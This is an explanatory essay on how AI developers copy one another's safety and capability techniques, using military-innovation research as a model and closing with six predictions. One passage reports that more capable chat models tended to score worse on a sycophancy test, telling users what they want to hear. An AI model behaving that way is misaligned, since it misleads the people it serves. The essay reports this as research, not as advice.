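# How safety techniques spread between competing AI developers, compared with capability techniques

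## What does it mean for a technique to spread from one AI developer to another?

Diffusion is the spread of a technique from the organisation that first used it to others. Scholars have traced it in farming, industry and war. It also happens among AI developers, meaning the companies and institutes that train their own large AI models. One developer finds a better way to train, test or run a model, and months or years later a rival starts using it too. Many of these techniques make models more capable. Others make models safer or help people find out how dangerous a model is. The two kinds may spread at different speeds. If capability techniques spread faster, developers that catch up with the leaders will have powerful models with weak safeguards.

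At the end of 2026, a handful of companies lead AI development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing power of five, all American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), Wu, Denain and Ho picked out six of the most notable Chinese firms: the start-ups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the larger platform companies ByteDance and Alibaba.

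Users see little difference between the best American and Chinese models. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models and vote, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week to 22 November with 1,527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1,488. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means voters would pick Google's model over Kimi K3 about 56 times in 100. The votes measure preference, and the gap on hard tasks may be wider.

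### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which a developer builds a model. Staff first gather a huge number of examples from across the internet and clean them. In pre-training, the model processes this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge.

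Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour. Developers show it good answers, reward outputs that human raters like, or reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as maths problems. They alternate this training with tests until the results satisfy them. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, and release the whole system. Some also publish the model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter. After release, developers watch how people use the system and update it.

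Both kinds of technique enter all along this line.

| Stage | A technique for capability | A technique for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pre-training | Removing duplicates, so that the model learns more from the same computing power | Removing texts on dangerous biology |
| Post-training | Rewarding maths and coding answers that a computer can check | Training the model on known attacks, so that it resists them |
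| Testing | Scoring the model on hard problems in science or programming | Testing whether the model could help a novice make a weapon |
| Release and after | Adding software that lets the model plan and use tools | Filtering requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse |

The stage of development at which a technique is applied limits how quickly a rival can copy it. A developer can build its own version of a rival's filter and attach it to a model already in service, but it has to wait for its next pre-training run to remove dangerous biology from its training data. A long delay in filtering training data may therefore be due entirely to the timing of training runs, not to reluctance.

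### Capability techniques and safety techniques

A capability technique is a method a developer adopts to make a model do more, or do the same things more cheaply. A safety technique is one a developer adopts to find, understand or reduce a model's harmful behaviour or misuse.

Safety techniques fall into three families. Safety evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous ability or behaves in a harmful way. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do. Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings, and one such tool looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity while it answers. The third family is training methods and safeguards, such as a content filter that blocks a request for bomb-making instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper,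 Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) also includes research on making society more resilient, with measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Developers mostly don't copy these measures from one another, so the comparison leaves them out.

Capability research, which trains stronger models, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm, compete for the same computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's computing power among both kinds of research and serving customers, so whatever one uses is unavailable to the other two.

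They also differ in what counts as success. Capability work has to show what a system can do; safety work, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), has to show what nobody can make it do. A developer that copies a capability technique can look for the benefit in a test score. A developer that copies a safeguard and scores 99.9 percent still has to worry about the other 0.1 percent, because attackers will go looking for it. It seems to follow that a rival can check its copy of a capability technique fairly quickly and may never be quite sure of its copy of a safeguard. (Running somebody else's published test is an easier matter.)

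### Techniques that do both jobs

These definitions depend on why a developer adopts a method, and developers often have two reasons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer, can make the model both less harmful and more useful to customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that finds flaws in software, which helps both defenders who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that self-supervised learning, where a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its own data, raises accuracy and can also make models more robust and easier to monitor. The paper proposes asking whether a piece of research improves the balance between safety and general capability, since a better safety score may come with an equal gain in capability.

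Ren, Basart and colleagues measured the overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each of a few dozen chat models' results on 12 ability tests into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they checked whether the more capable models also ranked higher on well-known safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that one reversed the other.

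Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, the correlation was 0.81. Two capability tests typically correlated with each other at about 0.68, so these two "safety" tests behaved much like capability tests, and a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Other tests gave quite different results. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse.

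Ren and colleagues studied tests, and the models they used are now old, so their result doesn't show how any particular technique would fare. It is still a good reason not to accept the label "safety" without checking. Rivals have a commercial motive to copy methods that improve both safety and capability, so counting all such methods as safety techniques would make safety techniques in general seem to spread easily. A comparison of how fast the two kinds of technique spread should therefore count methods that do both separately.

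### Four things that look like spread

Suppose one developer publishes a new method and, a few months later, a rival's model performs just as well. This isn't enough to conclude that the method spread, because four different things could have happened.

A rival's researchers may read the paper and understand the method without using it. Casper and colleagues describe a gap between the state of the art in safety and what developers do in practice, and they judge that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods.

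A technique's use has spread when a rival has built it into its own work. Use may fail to spread because there is nothing yet to copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this innovation problem from an adoption problem in frontier safety policies, where developers publish which severe risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Mature practices for governing risk may exist that many developers have not taken up, which would be an adoption problem and therefore a failure of diffusion. For analysing risk, perhaps no developer has a mature practice, which would be an innovation problem rather than a failure of diffusion.

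Results can spread without any shared method, when a rival reaches the same performance in a different way. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-2026, Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had expected to wait at least six months longer for a Chinese model that came near the best American ones. The release showed that the performance had spread, but it couldn't by itself show which methods Moonshot had in common with its American rivals. Similarly, Casper and colleagues' estimate that open-weight models run 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones measures a lag in results, so it can't by itself show which methods the developers share.

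Distillation shows especially clearly that a capability can spread without the technique that produced it. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have managed this with as few as 1,000 examples. The new model gains much of the stronger model's skill, but its developer may never learn how the rival produced that skill. Developers can also reach the same safety result by different methods. Two models may both fail to answer a dangerous question, one because its developer removed the relevant texts from the training data, the other because a filter blocked the question.

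Independent invention is the hardest of the four to rule out. Developers read the same papers and face the same problems, so two of them can develop the same method separately. An observer who sees only a short gap between the dates will mistake this for quick copying. Evidence that the later developer had started work before the earlier one published would settle the matter, and citations or staff movements might too, but outsiders seldom have such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the public knows little about how developers build, safeguard and test their most advanced models.

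### How deep adoption goes

Even "use" covers a lot of ground. One developer mentions a technique in a policy document. Another delays a launch because of what the technique revealed. Both have adopted it in some sense, and a count that treats them alike is close to worthless. Four depths of adoption keep them apart:

1. *Announced.* The developer says in public that it uses the technique or will use it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety policy. Publication alone takes a company no further than this.
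2. *Tried.* The developer has applied the technique to a real model at least once. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, an exercise that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) holds up as an example of cooperation. One exchange is a trial, whatever its merits.
3. *Routine.* The developer applies the technique to every new model, or all the time. Filters on what users ask and what models answer are a likely case, since they are in wide use.
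4. *Able to change a release decision.* The developer acts differently because of the technique. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Here the assessment changed the terms of release.

The scale also works for capability techniques. At its deepest level, a developer would not ship a model without the technique. But outsiders have a harder time seeing how deeply a developer has adopted a safety technique. Customers notice when a model gets better at programming, but they can't easily tell whether its developer ran a safety test for every release or only once, for a paper.

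### Measuring the adoption lag

The adoption lag, $L_i = t_i - t_0$, is the time between the first developer's use of a technique at time $t_0$ and follower $i$'s use of it at time $t_i$. A developer may announce a technique in March, try it in June and make it routine two years later, so a lag is hard to interpret without knowing which depth of adoption it refers to.

Lags between developers are also hard to measure, because observers mostly know when a developer published a technique, which can be long after the developer began using it. If the first developer used a technique for a year before publishing it, counting from publication makes a follower's lag look a year too short. The lag looks too long if the follower waits to disclose its own use.

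Take an invented example in which the dates are known. One developer introduces a technique, and five others could adopt it. Three do, after 3, 5 and 8 months. Two have still not adopted it after 24 months, when the observer stops counting. There are three natural ways to sum this up:

- The mean lag of the adopters is (3 + 5 + 8) / 3, or about 5.3 months.
- The median over all five is 8 months. In order, the lags are 3, 5, 8, more than 24 and more than 24, and the middle one is 8 whatever the two holdouts do later.
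- The share adopting within 24 months is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent.

The 5.3-month average understates how long the technique takes to spread because it leaves out the two developers that had not adopted it after 24 months. Their exact lags are unknown, but the mean over all five developers must exceed (3 + 5 + 8 + 24 + 24) / 5 = 12.8 months. If either of the two never adopts the technique, that mean has no finite value.

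This can reverse a comparison. If all five followers adopt another technique, after 3, 5, 8, 10 and 14 months, the adopters' mean is 8 months. By that measure, the technique that two developers did not adopt spread faster than the one that all five adopted. The medians are both 8 months. Only the shares, 60 percent against 100 percent, show the difference, so a lag should always appear with the share.

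The error is largest for new techniques. If the observer in the first example had stopped after 6 months, the adopters' mean would have been 4 months, 40 percent would have adopted, and the median would still have been unknown. A fair comparison between an old capability technique and a new safety technique has to cover the same length of time after each one's first use.

It also has to specify which developers count as potential followers. Adding five developers that don't adopt the technique to the first example would lower the share from 60 to 30 percent but leave the adopters' mean at 5.3 months. Those five belong in the count only if they had some use for the technique, and deciding that takes judgement about each developer and each method.

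## Why do some armed forces copy a rival's innovation quickly while others cannot?

Political scientists disagree about why some armed forces copy a rival's innovation within a few years while others that seem just as keen never do.

An older view holds that states have little choice about copying their rivals. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that no world government can protect one state from another, so a state that fights with worse methods than its rivals risks defeat. It therefore imitates whichever power is most successful, and the weapons of the major powers come to "look much the same all over the world", a line that Gilli and Gilli (2019) quote in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. João Resende-Santos later tested Waltz's claim on South America, where Chile, Argentina and Brazil had rebuilt their armies on European models while they feared one another,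 much as Waltz would expect.

Copying should also be cheaper than inventing, because an imitator does less research and avoids the inventor's dead ends. It can then spend the savings on improvements. In 1905 Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built ships, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts.

Gilli and Gilli point out that if copying were always easy, nobody would have much reason to pay for inventing anything. Many actors in real danger don't copy their rivals. Few navies ever took up carrier warfare, and 192 of the 233 terrorist groups in one well-known dataset never adopted suicide attacks, although these were far deadlier than other attacks. Competition can't explain why so many groups don't copy their rivals, though it may explain why they would want to.

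### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, an actor needs enough money to buy or build the equipment and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz called this combination adoption capacity.

Horowitz's theory is about major changes in how leading armed forces fight, which usually involve more than new equipment. Carrier warfare, for example, involves running a fleet around its aircraft as well as having aircraft carriers. Other states start to respond at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when the innovation is first used in a way that shows roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima.

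Any follower then has to meet two demands. Financial intensity is how much money the innovation takes. It depends mostly on the cost of each unit of equipment, and it is lower when the equipment also has civilian uses, because the spending then serves more than one purpose. Organisational capital is an organisation's ability to change its structure, training and habits. This is much harder to observe, and Horowitz uses three indicators for it, which the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his work sets out:

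- *Critical task focus* is how narrowly an organisation defines its job, which Horowitz judges from internal documents. The US Army in Vietnam saw its job as applying overwhelming firepower, and it struggled to take up counterinsurgency.
- *Experimentation* is how much an organisation spends on trying out new methods, which he takes from budgets.
- *Organisational age* is the number of years since the state last changed regime or lost a major war. Old organisations tend to have more people whose careers depend on existing methods, and more who can block a change. By this count the German army of the 1930s was young and the French army, which had won the last war, was old.

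Horowitz uses the first mover's organisational capital to estimate how much an innovation requires. This is unreliable, because the first mover may have been more flexible than it needed to be.

A follower can adopt an innovation successfully if it has both the financial resources and the organisational capital that the innovation requires. Because it needs both, a rich but rigid organisation can fail where a poorer, more flexible one succeeds. *Emerging Technology + International Security* (2024), a set of MIT lecture slides by Lin-Greenberg, gives the theory's predictions for each combination of the two factors.

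| Cost | Organisational change | Predicted spread | Likely effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small, with a short lead for the first user | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Strengthens powers that are already rich | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens existing powers, with a longer lead for the first user | Blitzkrieg, suicide terrorism |
| High | High | Slow | Large and lasting shift in power | Carrier warfare |

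A state can respond to a rival's innovation by adopting it, looking for a way to counter it, allying itself with a power that has it, or becoming neutral. Some states don't copy a rival because another response suits them better, and a count of adopters doesn't separate them from states that tried to copy and failed.

### Aircraft carriers

Between the world wars, the British, American and Japanese navies had similar aviation technology. Britain led at first but fell behind the other two. The Royal Navy was more hierarchical than the American navy, and its young officers had little reason to expect their seniors to listen to their ideas about aviation. Naval officers first valued aircraft for spotting targets for battleships. To use carriers fully, a navy had to make aircraft its main weapon, which meant training people for new jobs, promoting aviators and rewriting its battle plans. The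 dissertation *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period* finds that technology and outside pressure initially pushed Japan's navy to change, and that senior officers then sped up the change by reorganising the navy around a new theory of victory.

Organisation may not fully explain the difference. *Naval Air Operation*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites the historian Geoffrey Till's view that Britain fell behind largely because of its strategic environment. The paper adds that disarmament between the wars also hurt Britain. With only three navies to compare, it is hard to separate these causes.

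By the summer of 1945 the United States had more carriers than all other countries combined, according to *Passing the Baton*, a history of carriers in the Pacific war. The years that followed are better evidence for Horowitz. He found a gap between the spread of the ships and the spread of carrier warfare as a practice, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. A long-range anti-ship missile costs up to a little over $1 million, and the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford cost more than $13 billion, according to Gady (2019) in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*.

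How slowly carrier warfare has spread depends on what counts as adopting it. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz seems to require a supercarrier with a full escort. By that standard, the United States would be the only successful adopter, and France's smaller *Charles de Gaulle* would count as a failure. The reviewer prefers to measure adoption by degrees, which seems right because a navy with one working carrier has clearly copied at least part of the innovation.

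Horowitz's book has two other cases about states, nuclear weapons and battleships. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but even a crude one is powerful, so an armed force doesn't have to reorganise much to benefit. They have become easier to acquire as information has spread and more scientists have gained experience. Many states that could have built them chose American protection instead. North Korea is a problem for the theory, because it built them despite being one of the world's poorest countries. Battleships fall in the middle on both cost and organisational change.

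### Suicide terrorism

Suicide terrorism is cheap but, according to Horowitz, requires a lot from an organisation. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) cites a figure of about $150 for the materials in one attack, so money shouldn't stop any group. But a group has to find people who are willing to die, change how it trains them, and accept losing whatever they know when they die. Members whose standing depends on other kinds of attack have reason to resist the change.

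Hezbollah, a Lebanese group, launched the first modern suicide bombing campaign in 1982, the year it formed, before it had any settled way of operating. The know-how then seems to have spread partly in person. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them members of Hamas, to Lebanon, where they apparently trained with Hezbollah. Before its 1998 attacks on US embassies in East Africa, Al Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah despite their religious differences. Al Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but it lacked tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down and mostly learn by working with those who have it.

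Older groups were slower to adopt suicide bombing. Fatah, the leading Palestinian group, adopted it only during the Second Intifada, after the Al Aqsa Martyrs Brigade was formed. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it.

Horowitz also ran a statistical test on the 233 terrorist groups, out of 823 active between 1968 and 2006, that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. In his simplest model, each extra year of a group's age lowered its odds of adoption by about 6 percent. The figure was about 5 percent when he controlled for groups' motives, their region and their links to Al Qaeda.

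The effect of age was concentrated in religious groups. Their estimated chance of adopting was 50 to 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent at year 15 and 15 percent at year 22. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5 percent in the first five years, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz suggests that religious networks carried the tacit knowledge. A group outside them might have been flexible enough to adopt but had nobody to learn from.

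### Does age measure flexibility?

Gilli and Gilli re-examined this case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it doesn't support the theory. Horowitz replied, and they answered him in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

Their most damaging point is that Horowitz calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group had long since disappeared. A group that lasted one year therefore counts as 23 years old if it formed in 1983, but 1 year old if it formed in 2005. So Horowitz's result shows that groups founded later were more likely to adopt the tactic, and flexibility is only one possible reason. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by which time every terrorist group knew about the tactic.

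Horowitz answered that his core prediction was about whether a group formed before or after the tactic first appeared. He also ran new tests that controlled for the last year a group was active and left out groups that had disappeared before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed this but said the new tests still couldn't separate flexibility from exposure, because a group active from 1977 to 1987 saw far fewer suicide campaigns than one active from 1987 to 1997.

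They preferred to measure rigidity by size, because much of the business research behind the theory is about why large firms struggle with disruptive change. Size had either no effect or the opposite of the expected one, with larger groups more likely to adopt. Horowitz objected that his theory makes no prediction about size and that their size bands, one of which ran from 100 to 1,000 members, were too broad.

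They also disagreed about motive. Horowitz assumed that every group had an interest in the tactic, so his analysis treats every group that didn't adopt it as unable to. Gilli and Gilli estimated each group's incentive from the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army it faced. Groups that faced more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt the tactic, and in seven of nine models that included this measure, the theory's key variable was no longer statistically significant. Horowitz replied, reasonably, that tanks have little to do with how well protected a police station or a bus is, but even a loose measure of incentive is better than none.

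The statistics can't support the claim about organisational age, but they don't refute the broader idea that an actor's organisation limits what it can copy. Gilli and Gilli accept that idea and have found it to be true of drone warfare. The evidence on tacit knowledge is somewhat stronger, since it includes accounts of who trained whom. But a group that has already decided to adopt a tactic will look for a teacher, so contact with an expert may be a result of the decision as well as a cause. Braun and Genkin's *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (2014) offers an explanation based on how collectivist a group's culture is, rather than on capacity or incentive.

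### Complexity and absorptive capacity

Horowitz regards equipment as fairly easy to copy for anyone who can afford it, and the organisation needed to use it as the hard part. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced equipment has also become very hard to copy because it is much more complex than it used to be. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 of 2006 on 1.7 million.

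Components can interfere with one another, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of components. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ components, which is about 45,000 pairs for 300 components and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and a rival that steals the design may not know which those are.

Gilli and Gilli draw on absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed the idea around 1990 in their research on firms. Firms' absorptive capacity depends largely on what they already know, and they build it up partly by doing their own research. A follower therefore has to do some of the same kind of work as the leader to be able to use the leader's results.

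In the early twentieth century, an industrial country could get much of the capacity to copy a rival's weapons from its ordinary factories. Skills from making bicycles and sewing machines helped firms make cars, and Rolls-Royce delivered reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting production. Modern weapons need laboratories, machine tools and experience that have few other uses. During the Cold War, Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but the Soviet Union's own milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

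A follower with the right machines may still lack the tacit knowledge needed to copy an innovation. The United States had this problem even with its own work when it tried to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Remaking it successfully took ten years and cost more than $90 million. Knowledge is also spread across more people than before. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a single defector could take only a small part of that knowledge to a rival.

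In the notation for adoption capacity, this is a third condition, $K_i \ge k$, where $K_i$ is the follower's accumulated know-how and $k$ is the know-how the innovation requires. Money can raise $K_i$, but only slowly.

### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers that each tried to copy the most advanced weapon of their day. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Britain had about five decades of relevant experience, while Germany had been building warships for little more than one decade. Admiral Tirpitz, who led the German navy, had even obstructed research on the turbines such a ship needed.

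Germany still caught up in three to five years, and much of its progress came from its civilian industry. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as effective as eight inches from a British firm, and the strong German chemical industry helped to improve the guns' propellant. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit their target. Horowitz explains part of this success differently. *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, and Germany had fewer of them to hold on to.

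China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with advantages that Germany had lacked. Its military spending rose roughly tenfold between 1991 and 2017, it had wide access to foreign technology, and it used cyber espionage on a huge scale. The basic science was also public. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) recounts that a Soviet physicist published in 1962 the explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, and that Russia and China extensively examined an American F-117 lost over Serbia in the 1990s.

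Gilli and Gilli judged that after 20 years China's aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22. Tiny manufacturing errors can make a stealth aircraft more visible to radar, as happened with an F-117 when three screws stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch. Engines were another obstacle. Mauro Gilli told Gady that China had been working on them since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in the past decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

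Two cases a century apart differ in many ways besides complexity, so they can't prove the argument on their own. Japan's F-2 fighter provides further evidence. Japan was rich, led the world in high technology at the time and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Even so, the F-2 was no better than the American F-16C that Japan based it on, and it cost at least twice as much to produce.

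Gilli and Gilli argue that some manufacturing skills take many years to learn, however much a government wants them. This is their reply to political scientists, who often object that a state with enough political will can find a way. In the interview, Gady raised a different objection, that a follower can buy cheap missiles rather than copy an expensive platform. Mauro Gilli called this valid, but noted that China has also built carriers, fighters and submarines, so presumably it doesn't think missiles are enough.

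In *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh each responded to Gilli and Gilli's article, and Gilli and Gilli replied. Their disagreement with Horowitz matters most for predicting how fast an innovation will spread. A rich follower with a flexible organisation should catch up quickly if equipment is easy to copy, but even that follower may need decades of practice first if Gilli and Gilli are right.

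Gilli and Gilli's evidence on China ends in 2018, and they argued that imitation had become much slower, not impossible. More recently, The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* has argued that China has caught up with the West and even overtaken it. This is an opinion piece about technology in general, so it can't establish whether China has matched the F-22. In any case, catching up after 25 years would fit Gilli and Gilli's argument much better than catching up in five. The argument also has a limited scope, since they say in a brief for the NATO Defense College that it applies especially to ships and aircraft that have to operate against capable opponents.

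### The pressure of a visible threat

Capacity doesn't explain when a follower starts trying to copy an innovation. The German navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903, but its yards went on developing obsolete designs until late 1905, and it ignored intelligence about *Dreadnought*. It accepted that its long-range gunnery was inadequate and began work on a better rangefinder only after the British had a ship that could sink German ones.

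A state may stop pursuing an innovation when the threat that prompted it is removed. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme after the United States extended its nuclear protection. This is hard to explain by capacity alone, because South Korea still had the money and skills. But China's long trouble with jet engines shows that a strong motive isn't enough by itself.

Five factors help predict how quickly a rival will copy an innovation: its financial cost, how much the rival would have to reorganise, how much of the know-how is tacit, how complex the innovation is, and whether the rival sees a threat that makes copying urgent. These factors can conflict. A cheap method may spread slowly because it disrupts established careers, while rivals who are frightened enough and already have the experience to build an expensive one may adopt it quickly.

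## What would this research predict for AI developers?

Each of the five factors has a counterpart in an AI company. Financial cost is mostly computing power and staff time. Reorganisation means changing who does what, especially who decides when a model is ready for release. Tacit knowledge is what researchers learn by running a method many times. Complexity depends on how many other parts of the model or its training a method can disturb. The threat is usually commercial, since a rival with a better method may take a developer's customers.

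The table scores six techniques on these factors. The scores are judgements from how each technique works, not measurements.

| Technique | Cost | Reorganisation | Tacit knowledge | Complexity | Visible threat to those without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training method for reasoning | High: long training runs | Low: existing teams can use it | High: many unwritten choices | High: changes the whole model | High: test scores and customers reveal the gap |
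| Published test set | Low: cheap to run | Low: one small team is enough | Low: instructions come with it | Low: leaves the model alone | Low: few customers ask for the results |
| Internal team able to block a release | Low in salaries, high if it delays a launch | High: executives give up power | Medium: knowing when to object | Low: no technical change | Low until something goes wrong |
| Interpretability tool | Medium: specialists and computing power | Low to run, high if findings can stop a release | High: results are hard to read | High: needs refitting to each model | Low: customers can't see it |
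| Safety training recipe | Medium: extra training and testing | Low: existing teams can use it | High: the right balance takes practice | High: can damage other skills | Medium: users notice harmful answers |
| Misuse filter | Medium: checks every request | Low: one team can maintain it | Medium: tuning takes experience | Low: attaches to a finished model | Medium: misuse can become news |

A new way of training models to reason is expensive, but the expense is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a developer can use the same chips for all its other work. Horowitz's financial intensity depends on how far the spending serves only the innovation, as well as on the amount. The know-how is probably harder to get. Such training needs environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can mark, and a rival that reads a paper about the method doesn't get the environments or the staff who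 build them. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another that builds long, realistic tasks.

The team that can block a release is the hardest to score. Its salaries are a small expense, and the large cost comes only when it delays a model that could be earning money. A developer can therefore set up the team cheaply and overrule it later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers, recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

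Anthropic has built safety into its legal structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors. The filing also reports that the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. To copy this arrangement, a rival would have to change its charter and its shareholders' rights.

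Competition also gives a developer more to lose by holding a model back. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic would no longer hold off on developing a model on its own just because it did not yet know how to make the model safe. Mowshowitz interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

### Six predictions

1. *Cheap, self-contained techniques spread first.* Published test sets and misuse filters should become routine at most developers sooner after their first use than interpretability tools do. The prediction fails if interpretability tools become routine just as quickly.
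2. *Techniques that need reorganisation spread late, or only on paper.* Developers should announce teams with power over releases long before any such team stops one. It would count against this if several developers gave a team the final word within a year or two of the first, and those teams then held back models that executives wanted to release.
3. *Recipes full of tacit knowledge move with people.* A developer should adopt a rival's training recipe soon after hiring someone who has used it. If developers that hired nobody reproduce the recipe from a paper just as fast, the prediction is wrong.
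4. *Techniques that also improve the product spread like capability techniques.* A method that makes a model both safer and more useful should have about the same adoption lag, and the same share of adopters, as a capability technique of similar cost and difficulty. The prediction fails if the method spreads as slowly as one whose only benefit is safety.
5. *Younger organisations adopt sooner.* This should hold mainly for techniques that need reorganisation, since age shouldn't affect how fast a developer can run a test. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, all founded in 2023, should be quicker than Google DeepMind or Meta to give a safety team power over releases. Evidence that the older companies did so first would count against it.
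6. *Developers that do their own safety research copy complex techniques sooner.* This follows from absorptive capacity. It fails if developers with no safety research of their own take up interpretability tools as fast as those with a lot.

If a developer hires someone and then adopts a method that person knows, that doesn't prove the third prediction, because the developer may have decided to adopt the method before the hire, as with Al Qaeda's visits to Hezbollah. Sudden departures would be a better test because the new employer doesn't choose when those people become available. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, had left. One could check whether the developers they joined adopted OpenAI's safety methods sooner than developers they didn't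 join.

The fifth prediction is the least well supported, because there are problems with Horowitz's statistics on the age of terrorist groups. A company's age is also hard to separate from its founders' aims. If Anthropic, founded in 2021, adopts safety techniques early, this may be because its founders cared about safety, not because it is young.

The second prediction could come true for another reason. A developer has to reorganise to create a team that can block releases, but such a team also costs money and wins few customers, so a developer might lack one simply because it doesn't want one. To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare how quickly two other kinds of technique spread: profitable ones that require a developer to reorganise, and self-contained safeguards that drive customers away. If the profitable techniques spread quickly and the safeguards slowly,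 motive matters more than organisation.

### How much capacity do developers have for safety?

Money doesn't limit the richest developers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Developers' funding is much easier to find out than the share of their staff, research or computing power they give to safety.

The best-known count of safety staff comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called it a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's summary of the column in *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. Mentat objects that the count doesn't define safety work, so a broader or narrower definition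 could change the share a lot.

The number of specialists a developer has is probably a better predictor of which techniques it can copy than their share of its staff. Two hundred specialists can try out many of a rival's methods, while a team of three would struggle with one complicated tool.

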